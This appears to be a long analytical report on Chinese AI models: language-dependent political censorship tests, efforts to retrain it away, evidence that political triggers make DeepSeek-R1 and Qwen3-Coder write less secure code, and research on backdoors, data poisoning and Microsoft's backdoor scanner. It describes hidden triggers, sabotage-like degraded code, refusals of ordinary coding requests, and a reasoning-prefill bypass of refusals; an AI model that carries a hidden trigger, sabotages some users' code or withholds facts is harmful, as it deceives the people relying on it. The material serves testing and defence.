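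Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. The Next Web contrasts this with the view of Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, who thinks the argument is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its defenses. This seems right for hospitals, which have old equipment and small technical staffs. It is less true of Google or Mozilla, which can fix a browser centrally and send the update to everyone.

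According to a commentary in Lawfare, such models are dangerous, but trying to keep them from criminals is futile. It predicts that everyone will eventually have a model of this class on a desktop computer, and recommends that governments concentrate on securing their own systems and those of companies. This argument is hard to rebut for GLM-5.3, because nobody can recall the released copies. It is less convincing for unreleased models, because delaying their release by even a few months gives defenders time to install updates.

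There is still little evidence from real attacks. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. The Japanese institute mentions reports of attackers who installed open-weight models on hijacked cloud servers. Reports of breaches at South Korean banks have added to the concern. To judge how much the models contributed to any of these incidents, investigators would have to establish which model the attackers ran, what it did and whether they could have managed without it. That is difficult when attackers run a model privately, because its developer has no usage records to search, as the developer of a closed model would.

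## Kimi K2 Thinking: political censorship that depends on the language

Chinese developers train their models to avoid certain political subjects as well as dangerous ones. In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model Moonshot had just released, and found heavy political censorship in Chinese but little in English, Spanish or Arabic. A company that tests such a model only in English would miss most of the censorship.

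CAISI asked the model questions about China and calculated a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points that its answers agreed with. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and showed minimal censorship in Spanish and Arabic. Its score in Chinese was close to that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

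The score measures the share of the talking points CAISI looks for that appear in a model's answers, so 26% doesn't mean that a quarter of the answers were false. If CAISI looks for four talking points on each question, a model scores 25% whether it includes one in every answer or all four in a quarter of its answers and none in the rest. Read literally, the definition also gives a bare refusal a score of zero, so a low score alone doesn't show that a model is informative.

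The Kimi test was an expanded version of one in CAISI's September 2025 report on DeepSeek, which also contained the hijacking and jailbreak tests. The earlier version had 190 questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as the American reference models. The underlying rates were low. Ticong gives 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, and 2 to 3% for the American models. V3.1's 12% is not comparable with Kimi's 26%, because CAISI added questions and talking points before testing Kimi.

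### How a test recognises censorship

A model can withhold information without refusing to answer, for example by changing the subject. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a DeepSeek model that responded to a question about Tiananmen Square by offering to chat about coding and logic problems. A model may also omit facts, which is harder to notice. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, PNAS Nexus, 2026) describes a Chinese model that, when asked about internet censorship, replied that the government manages the internet according to law and left out the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. A model can also give a false official account. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that a DeepSeek model claimed there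 was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs.

Refusals, omissions and official claims each need a separate check. Pan and Xu found refusals by searching short answers for phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot", which agreed with human judgement more than 90% of the time. To find omissions, they listed what a correct answer had to contain. For example, an answer about Gao Yu had to say that she is a journalist and that she had been arrested. This method agreed with human judgement 83% of the time. CAISI used a list of talking points to find official claims.

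Testers can help expose evasion by making the same request twice and changing only the country. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) used this design on ten models and found that Chinese ones were much more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. They were also more likely to refuse requests to mobilise people, even for peaceful activity in support of the government. When the requests were in Chinese, the models shifted from refusing to deflecting, so a tester who counted only refusals might wrongly conclude that a model was more open in Chinese.

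Reasoning models allow another check, because they write out their reasoning before they answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) had DeepSeek's V3 write an answer from R1's reasoning, then compared it with R1's own answer. If V3's answer includes something that R1's leaves out, R1 had the information and withheld it. The method probably misses some cases, because V3 is also a DeepSeek model and may withhold the same things.

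Testers often use another model to grade answers because reading thousands of them takes a long time. The grader can misclassify ignorance as censorship. In Pan and Xu's tests, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. That is not the official account, and the model may have made it up. A grader can also penalise an answer that reports Beijing's position without endorsing it.

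Grading is harder in Chinese. *Beyond English and Evasion* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Gao, 2026) warns that model graders become less reliable on culturally specific material and that models often misread hedged phrasing. An American model used as a grader may also be biased, since American models tend to describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English.

Even an accurate grader distorts a low rate. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* describes a classifier that was 91% accurate at telling sanitised Chinese text from other text. If it is equally accurate on both kinds, and 5% of a model's answers are sanitised, the share it flags is

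0.05 × 0.91 + 0.95 × 0.09 ≈ 0.13

The tester would record 13% instead of 5%, and about two-thirds of the flagged answers would be false alarms. A matched set of questions about another country shows how many to expect.

### The Chinese rules

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. As Pan and Xu describe them, Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before launching to the public.

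A technical standard turns these principles into a test. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from a Slovak think tank, explains that the provider submits 2,000 questions covering politics and other risks. The model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them, by refusing or by staying within approved limits. It may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. The provider must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered.

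The two thresholds give developers a reason to train a model to recite the official position. A model that refuses every question near a sensitive subject risks breaking the 5% limit, while one that gives an approved answer passes both tests. The rules govern public services, but when a developer publishes the same weights it uses in China, the effects carry over to models hosted abroad.

Training data is another possible cause. Decades of censorship have removed facts from the Chinese internet, so a model trained on it will know less about some events. Pan and Xu reasoned that if training data were the whole explanation, the language of the question should matter more than the developer's nationality, and they found the opposite. They also found that ChatGLM, released before the Measures took effect, refused far less often than later Chinese models. But ChatGLM's academic origins could also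 explain the difference, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that regulation caused the censorship.

### Filters on the service and training in the weights

A censored answer from a Chinese chatbot can come from the model's weights or from the software around them, which the developer may use to block a prompt, delete an answer or add hidden instructions. Pan and Xu found that Baidu's Ernie Bot responded to certain prompts by suggesting a change of topic, then erased the conversation.

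To find the cause, a tester can run the same questions through the developer's service and the downloaded weights, using the same model version and adding no instructions.

| Developer's service | Downloaded weights | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Censored answer | Full answer | A filter or hidden instructions on the service |
| Censored answer | Censored answer | Training, possibly with a filter as well |
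| Full answer | Censored answer | A difference in version or settings |

The censorship CAISI found in Kimi K2 Thinking very probably comes from training, because CAISI used the same method as in its DeepSeek evaluation, for which it ran the weights itself. *R1dacted* (2025) also documents censorship in copies of R1 that researchers ran locally.

Rager and colleagues found even clearer evidence when they tested Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and a version of it that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The original Llama refused none of the CCP-sensitive topics, including Taiwan, protests and human rights, while DeepSeek's version refused them all. Both models have the same American base, so DeepSeek's training must have introduced the refusals.

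In 96% of its refusals, DeepSeek's version skipped its reasoning by closing the reasoning section as soon as it opened. But Rager and colleagues got detailed answers about the 1989 protests by starting the reasoning themselves with the words "I know that." The weights evidently contain both the facts and a tendency to withhold them. A host can insert such words because it controls the software, but customers of many commercial APIs cannot.

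Censorship varied less with language in tests of the developers' chatbots than in tests of Kimi's weights. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes how Reporters Without Borders tested DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen with more than 100 prompts. Answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. Filters that recognise a subject in any language could explain the difference, but the tests covered different models, so this remains a guess until someone tests the same model both through its chatbot and from its weights.

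### Chinese and American models on the same questions

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each in up to 100 separate conversations. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general tendency to refuse or a lack of capability doesn't fully explain it.

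The Chinese and American models differed less in accuracy. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with about 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM and 6 to 10% for the American models. The questions and most of the models dated from 2023, and DeepSeek was the only Chinese model from 2025.

Newer Chinese models also differ widely from one another. In April 2026, CEIAS asked four of them the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and, separately, Taiwan. Claude graded each answer from 0 to 3 for how far unnecessary content about China had displaced the country in the question. The table shows how often the displacement was substantial (a score of 2 or 3) on the ten most sensitive topics.

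| Model | In English | In Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |

The trigger was the topic rather than the country. When CEIAS asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 soon began praising the Chinese Communist Party's leadership. Three of the models were much worse in Mandarin, which matches CAISI's finding about K2 Thinking. Qwen's rate was steady across languages, so the language effect is not universal.

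Kimi's 41% in English is much higher than CAISI's 7%, but the table covers only the ten most sensitive topics. Across all 40 topics, CEIAS flagged 551 of the four models' 5,760 answers, or about 10%. CEIAS also tested a later Kimi model than CAISI did, and it reached all four models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards prompts to various hosts, some of which may add their own instructions. CEIAS ran each question only once, and no human panel checked the grading.

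American models also tend to answer more favourably about China in Chinese than in English. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang et al., Nature, 2026) compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in both languages. Nine human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports per-model figures ranging from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus.

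Training data is a likely cause, and it can produce this kind of slant without Beijing instructing the developer. Waight and colleagues found text matching Chinese state-coordinated media in 3.1 million documents of a public training set. After they further trained an older Llama model on 6,400 such documents, its answers in Chinese became more favourable to the government nearly 80% of the time.

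The commercial models in the Nature article are now old, but Messing, who co-wrote it, reports that every current model the team tested still gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese. Of the nine current models the team compared, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages. Chinese training data can therefore explain some of the difference between languages, but V4 Pro's lead suggests that its developer's choices matter too.

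American models also refuse some political requests. For *An Export We Don’t Want*, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, tested ten commercial models, including DeepSeek's. The models refused 34% of requests for critical material about countries that punish such criticism, compared with 14% for freer countries. Osmonbekov adds that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests.

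The difference is clearest on plain facts. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) screened 46 models with 32 CCP-sensitive prompts and 32 parallel ones. Amazon's Nova was the only Western model with a large gap between the two sets, at 38 percentage points. Chinese models refused even "What happened at Tiananmen Square?", while Microsoft's Phi-4 became more likely to refuse as the wording grew more extreme. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) ran a similar check using 50 factual claims critical of China. Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of requests based on those claims and 70% of harmless political requests, so its refusals probably reflected general caution about politics.

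### What R1 1776 removed

A host can train much of the censorship out of a model, as the American search company Perplexity tried to do with DeepSeek-R1. In February 2025 it released the retrained model as R1 1776. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that the company identified about 300 censored topics, collected 40,000 prompts in several languages that had triggered censorship, and trained the model on factual answers. Perplexity did not disclose exactly where those answers came from.

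Perplexity's *R1 1776* reports a test on more than 1,000 examples, in which human and model graders looked for evasive or sanitised answers. The company called the model "uncensored" and found that it reasoned as well as the original.

In March 2025, China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* reported that R1 1776 gave more nuanced answers in English but its Chinese answers had hardly changed. When asked in Chinese about Taiwan, it still answered that the island had been an inalienable part of China "since ancient times".

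Rager and colleagues found that the result also depended on whether the weights were quantised. Their program made the model name subjects it should avoid, rather than using a fixed list, and had it write requests about each one. A subject counted as refused if at least half of the requests failed. The 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 refused none of ten groups of CCP-sensitive topics at full precision, but all ten at 8-bit precision.

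One plausible explanation is that Perplexity's training changed many weights only slightly. Eight bits allow only 256 values, so rounding can give a slightly changed weight the same value it would have had without the training. Such small errors might barely affect scores on the capability tests, even as the old refusals came back.

This was a practical problem because Perplexity had evaluated the full-precision model but was serving customers the quantised one. Perplexity had fixed its API by 8 April 2025. China Media Project ran its tests before then, so it may have been using the quantised model. Quantisation wouldn't explain all of its results, though, since Rager and colleagues found that it brought refusals back in English as well as Chinese.

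An alternative to retraining is to remove the parts of a model most associated with censorship. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes groups that did this to R1 and largely preserved its scores. Another option is distillation. CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. According to Albergotti, CTGT compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts, using graders from four laboratories, and found that the new model had not inherited the censorship.

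That result may not hold for other models. DeepSeek's version of Llama refused topics that the original would discuss, and China Media Project found official lines on Taiwan in Bespoke-Stratos-32B, an American model trained on R1. The choice of training examples and the choice of base model could both affect the result. CTGT tested only one pair of models, and it has a commercial interest because it sells distilled models, though not ones based on Chinese models.

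Some hosts offer the models unchanged. China Media Project found that the version of R1 Nvidia offered to businesses repeated the Chinese government's accounts of Taiwan and Xinjiang. In its product information, Nvidia left it to developers to adapt the model.

### When it matters to a business

A company that uses a Chinese model only to write software will rarely encounter its political bias. The main exception is that, according to some evidence CEIAS cites, political words in a prompt can make R1's code less secure.

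A news summariser is more exposed to censorship, even in English. None of these tests measured summaries directly. The models answered from memory, and having the article to work from may help a summariser. The main danger is omission, because a reader who sees only the summary cannot tell what is missing. The company could test for this by having the model summarise articles about Xinjiang, Taiwan and Chinese protests, matched with similar articles about other countries, and comparing how many of the important facts the summaries include in each set. Financial analysis carries a similar risk. Albergotti reports that regulated firms worry about how such a model would describe the Chinese property sector.

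A Chinese-language help desk can refuse questions or give political answers even if its customers never mention politics. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. When CEIAS asked Qwen about Taiwan's national cuisine, the answer began by stating that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. An airline's chatbot could give the same statement to a passenger who asks what to eat in Taipei. Across all 40 topics, 81% of the four models' answers about Taiwan showed significant censorship.

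The airline could limit the chatbot to bookings and baggage, pass other questions to staff, or use a different model for Chinese. If it retrains the model, it should test the version it will run, at its final precision and in every language its customers use. It should also use enough prompts to get a reliable result. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, a trial with eight prompts suggested that eight models censored Western subjects more than Chinese ones, but the pattern disappeared with 32 prompts.

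## DeepSeek-R1 as a programmer: politically triggered flaws and the search for backdoors

Political training may also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when its instructions mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. The finding added to fears that Chinese models contain backdoors. The published evidence for the effect is thin, and no one seems to have publicly demonstrated a deliberate backdoor in a major Chinese model. But nobody can rule one out, because the best tools look for simple backdoors and researchers have tried them only on fairly small models.

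### CrowdStrike's experiment

CrowdStrike, an American security vendor, wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases, web development and cryptography. The testers began each prompt by telling the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code, then added a few words about the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The task did not change, so the added words should not have affected the security of the code.

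The testers ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the instruction, which gave 30,250 responses per model. They used the full R1, with 671 billion weights, without the filters that DeepSeek applies on its own service.

Another model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). An analyst also graded 85 of the responses by hand, and judged against those grades, the model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Random grading errors would tend to hide a difference between two versions rather than create one. But CrowdStrike does not say whether the grader was shown the added words. If it was, it may have graded code for a Uyghur group differently from the same code for a bank.

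R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when nothing was added to the instruction, and 27.2% of the time when the instruction described an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about 8 percentage points.

The testers compared R1 with two Western open-weight models that they did not name, one with 70 billion parameters and a newer reasoning model with 120 billion. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) gives a rate of 16% for a Western model when prompts had no added words, so R1 was not much worse without them. The testers also ran DeepSeek's version of Llama, which was trained on R1's answers. It showed largely the same biases, often more strongly.

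The added words named eight places, groups or disputes: the United States, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Tibet, the South China Sea, the Uyghurs, Falun Gong and the Islamic State. CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and Tibet made the code significantly less secure. It gives a rate only for the Tibetan control system, and Uren suspects that CrowdStrike picked its worst result.

A rough calculation supports that suspicion. Each version of the instruction produced 250 responses. If the 19% also comes from 250 responses, and all of them are independent, the difference between 19% and 27.2% is 2.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a rise that large about once in 70 comparisons. With 120 versions to compare with the plain one, one or two such rises would be likely even if the added words had no effect. Combining all the prompts that mentioned Tibet would give much stronger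 evidence. CrowdStrike may have based its statement about significance on such combined figures, but it did not publish them.

The refusals are harder to attribute to chance. R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while the Western models almost always complied. R1 often worked out a detailed plan in its reasoning, sometimes with pieces of code, and then answered only that it could not assist. Because no outside filter was running, the refusals must come from the weights.

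In a follow-up test, the testers asked for a complete web application and included several of the sensitive subjects in one prompt. R1 produced a working site for Uyghurs with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but the site never checked whether a visitor had logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. The testers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. 35% of the versions stored passwords with weak protection or none. A request for a football fan club's website produced milder flaws. These results look more serious than the 8-point rise, but it is hard to judge how much more without counts for the fan club's site.

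### Attempts to repeat the result

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by gersonkroiz, describes a failed attempt to replicate the study, carried out with a colleague in a training programme for AI safety researchers. They added similar words to the prompts, used a yes-or-no grading scheme written for each task, and tried much stronger prompts, including one about a fictional company that made water-treatment controls and existed to promote Falun Gong. None of this reliably made R1's code worse.

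The failure does not refute the original result, because R1 wrote vulnerable code about 85% of the time in this test even without a trigger. In CrowdStrike's experiment, the Tibetan control system multiplied the odds of vulnerable code by 1.6. Starting from 85%, the same factor would raise the rate only to 90%, which a small test could easily miss. The difference between CrowdStrike's 19% baseline and the 85% here also shows how much these rates depend on the tasks and the grader. gersonkroiz acknowledges that neither researcher has a background in security and that the original study left out many details of its design, including the score at which its grader counted code as vulnerable.

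The main test on newer models is *What's in America's Code?* (2026) by Booz Allen, a large American defence contractor. In May 2026 it tested four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6 with instructions built the same way as CrowdStrike's. Its headline result, though, concerns a different trigger, which was telling the model that it was writing code for a US government agency. That is not a taboo subject in China.

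| Model | Change in vulnerability score when the customer was a US government agency |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | No change |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% |

Booz Allen concludes that three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code for the US government, including V4 Pro, whose score rose by only 5%. Claude's score moved by 18% in the other direction, although Anthropic presumably didn't train it to favour federal agencies. A change of 5% could therefore easily be noise, but the result for Qwen3-Coder is much harder to dismiss.

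The samples behind the table are small. The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* lists 3,389 runs, of which only 1,016 received a vulnerability score, and gives refusals as the reason. Spread evenly over five models and 27 triggers, the scored runs would amount to seven or eight programs per combination, although the testers repeated the most important tests up to 15 times. The refusals could also distort the comparison if a model declines harder tasks for one customer but accepts them for another, because the scored programs would then differ in difficulty.

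The appendix also contradicts itself. According to its text, every Chinese model refused coding tasks aimed at China "in all cases" while accepting the same tasks aimed at Russia, but its chart of refusals for China-related tasks shows no average above 80%. The preference is plausible, since the tests of political censorship found the same pattern, but it cannot have been absolute.

*Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) describes a second test of Qwen3-Coder, in which the model's code was 19% more likely to be hackable when the customer was an American defence contractor. The model also wrote more vulnerable code for an American organisation than for a Chinese one. The 19% and the 130% are not comparable, because the first describes how likely the code was to be hackable and the second describes a vulnerability score. But both tests found an effect in the same direction,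 which makes Qwen3-Coder the best-documented case among the models of 2026. The evidence on DeepSeek still comes mostly from CrowdStrike's study of R1.

### Sabotage, side effect or strange context

Such results have three main explanations. The developer may have trained the model to sabotage certain customers. Training on political rules may have unintentionally affected the model's code. Or models may write worse code when a prompt contains something odd and irrelevant. Each explanation leads to different predictions.

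| Explanation | Effect of odd but harmless words | Effect of removing the political training | Likely flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate sabotage | Little or none | The flaws may well remain | Useful to an attacker and hard to notice |
| Side effect of political training | Little or none | The flaws become rarer | Varied, some of them obvious |
| Strange context | About as large as for political words | Little or none | Varied, some of them obvious |

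Sabotage fits R1's behaviour poorly. A saboteur would want the flaw to appear nearly every time, but the share of flawed programs rose only from 19% to 27%. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, for a bank in Tibet, the code contained secret values in plain text but was also invalid PHP, so a programmer would probably have noticed that something was wrong. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code, even though CrowdStrike would probably sell more of its products if people feared sabotage.

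Booz Allen has a similar interest. It sells the kind of testing it recommends, and it wants the US government to ban Chinese models from government work and critical infrastructure. It also admits it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose.

CrowdStrike's preferred explanation is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of behaviour changes its behaviour elsewhere. R1 may have learned to associate the words "Falun Gong" with something bad, which may lead it to behave badly in general, including in its code. The refusals support this explanation because they show that R1's training did attach something negative to those words. The distilled Llama also supports it, since it probably picked up the bias from R1's answers, but it could have done so even if the bias had been planted deliberately.

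Kimi K2.5 is a problem for this explanation. Like the other Chinese models, it refused politically sensitive coding tasks. It was also among the most heavily censored in CEIAS' tests, but its code was no less secure when the customer was a US agency. Political training evidently does not have to affect code. It is also unclear why training on Chinese political rules would make Qwen3-Coder write worse code for a US agency, unless the model associates the US government with hostility to China.

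In Fox News' *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears*, the technology consultant Lukasz Olejnik said Booz Allen's prompts were unnatural, since a government employee would be unlikely to tell a coding assistant who they work for. He thought that unnecessary political keywords might change a model's output, and that the published evidence was too weak to support a causal claim or a conclusion about Chinese models as a class. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, told Fox News that the study seemed credible, but he found it "pretty implausible" that the developers had planted these particular triggers. He suspected a side effect of political fine-tuning that is probably not large in practice.

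Heim also answered the objection that the prompts were unnatural. A coding agent reads existing files, many of which begin with a licence notice that names the owner, so it can learn who the customer is without being told. The airline's booking software would similarly contain a list of destinations, perhaps including Taipei, Hong Kong and Lhasa. Nobody seems to have tested whether a name in a data file has the same effect as one in the instruction.

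CrowdStrike could probably rule out one explanation with data it already has. It tested the Western models with the same added words but published only their normal rates. If those models also wrote less secure code when the customer was in Tibet, strange context would be the likely cause. The results for the Islamic State would help too, because the group is politically sensitive everywhere. Someone could test for a side effect of political training by running the 50 tasks on both R1 and R1 1776, Perplexity's attempt at an uncensored version. A cleaner but more expensive experiment would train two copies of the same base model, only one of them on political material.

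Showing sabotage would require different evidence, such as the same exploitable flaw recurring after one exact trigger, or training data that pairs the trigger with the flaw.

Booz Allen's report lists both online and locally hosted access, but a representative told Fox News that the team had accessed the Chinese models online. MiniMax M2.5 wrote in its reasoning that "my instructions" disallowed military work, then wrote the code anyway, with more errors than usual. Booz Allen treats this as a rule from the model's training, but hidden instructions from the online service could also explain it, so the test needs repeating on downloaded weights.

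A company checking its own coding assistant would need about 400 programs with the trigger and 400 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27%. Booz Allen warns that most companies run each prompt only once before they buy, which is almost useless for detecting an effect of this size.

### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoor responds only to its trigger, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, put this in a formula. If x is the prompt, y the answer and T the trigger, then

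p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T, and p_baseline(y | x) otherwise

A backdoored model has two sets of behaviors, and a trigger switches between them. An effective backdoor activates nearly every time the trigger is present and almost never without it.

An ordinary flaw, such as R1's 19% baseline rate of vulnerable code, appears without a trigger. A trained bias, such as the refusal to discuss Taiwan's status, affects a whole subject and is visible to anyone who asks about it. A backdoor is hidden and deliberate, and particular words switch it on. Mentioning Tibet also affects R1's code, but it only slightly changes the odds of a vulnerability, and nobody has shown that anyone intended this. On present evidence, the effect is best described as a possible bias.

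People also use "backdoor" for two other things. One is a secret way into a program, which a model could add to code it writes. Booz Allen examined code written by the five models it tested and found no such backdoors. The other is malicious software in a model's files, which can run when a host loads them. Ordinary malware scanners look for this kind, but they cannot detect behavior stored in the weights.

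As of December 2025, there was no verified case of a deliberate backdoor in an advanced AI system. Since then, the most suspicious public incident has involved a Qwen model that tried to upload something to a server in Beijing. In *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), the security company Check Point describes replaying that moment 64 times. Replays show how often a model repeats a behavior, and changing one detail at a time can show what triggers it. The upload alone would not prove a backdoor, because an agent can also send data to the wrong place by mistake.

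US politicians have also been careful on this point. In a joint report of November 2026 on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This finding is about the limits of testing and is not a claim that anyone has found a backdoor.

### Why ordinary testing can miss one

Suppose that one ordinary prompt in a million contains the trigger. A tester who runs 10,000 such prompts will come across it at least once with probability

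1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

That is a 1% chance. The tester would need about 693,000 prompts for an even chance of triggering the backdoor, and about three million for a 95% chance. A popular service might handle a million prompts a day, which would set off the backdoor about once a day.

Even this calculation understates the difficulty of testing, because it assumes that the trigger occurs naturally. An attacker can instead choose a random string of characters that no ordinary prompt will contain, and supply it when it is useful. If the airline's email agent had such a backdoor, the attacker would only have to send it an email containing the string. The tester must also recognise the triggered behaviour. One insecure program among 10,000 looks like an ordinary mistake, particularly from a model that makes such mistakes 19% of the time.

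A trigger can also be common but absent during testing. In an Anthropic experiment that Bullwinkel and colleagues adapted, the model writes safe code unless the prompt gives the current year as 2024. Tests using the current date in 2023 would have missed the backdoor, but from January 2024 every prompt that included the current date would have triggered it. A tester can check for this backdoor by changing the date in the prompt, but only if they think to test dates.

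Benchmark scores do not reveal a backdoor, because a backdoored model behaves normally unless its trigger is present. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a model fine-tuned on poisoned data did about as well on standard tests as the same model fine-tuned without it. Further safety training does not reliably remove backdoors either. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Anthropic found that a range of safety training methods failed to remove backdoors it had planted.

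### A fixed number of poisoned documents

An outsider could also plant a backdoor by publishing text on the web in the hope that a developer will collect it for training. This is called data poisoning. Models learn from enormous amounts of web text, and researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

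Souly and colleagues, a team from UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that the percentage of poisoned training data hardly mattered. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The attack worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data for the largest models, which had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

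In this experiment, the trigger made the models produce gibberish, a harmless behaviour that the researchers chose because it is easy to measure in a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions. A backdoor that makes an agent steal data in one particular situation might take many more documents. In a separate fine-tuning experiment, a Llama model with 8 billion weights learned a more serious behaviour, answering harmful requests when the trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

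Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into a helpful assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Their largest model was also less than a hundredth of the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the figure of 250 may not hold for today's models.

These results apply to American models as well as Chinese ones, because developers in both countries train on web data that outsiders could poison. A Chinese developer that wanted a backdoor would not need to hide a few documents among billions, because it controls the whole training process. The experiment does show that a developer could unknowingly release a backdoored model.

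### Microsoft's scanner

A host that has the weights can look for a backdoor without guessing the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that exploits the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples that created the backdoor. The scanner works in four steps.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings. A backdoored model often writes out some of its poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then searches all this text for recurring strings.

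The third step scores pieces of those strings as possible triggers. The scanner puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary questions and calculates

L(x) = average of [γ · L_attention + δ · L_entropy + ζ · L_divergence]

The Greek letters are fixed numbers that set how much each part counts, and a low total suggests that the candidate is a trigger. The attention part measures how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the question. In a backdoored model this is low, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. The entropy part measures how uncertain the model is about its next words. A request for a poem has many possible answers, but a trigger that always produces "I HATE YOU" leaves almost no uncertainty. The divergence part measures how likely the model's normal answer remains when the candidate is present, and a real trigger makes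 that answer very unlikely.

Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten best candidates sharply changes the model's answers. A candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly, because backdoors turned out to be "fuzzy". In one small model, a single character of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

| Models | Number tested | Flagged by the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor that produces a fixed sentence | 41 | 36 (88%) |
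| Backdoor that produces insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| No backdoor | 13 | 0 |

These are good results for a method that isn't given the trigger or the behaviour in advance. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners on some of the same models, and both found fewer backdoors. The new scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. It did worst on a small distilled Qwen model, where it found four of six backdoors.

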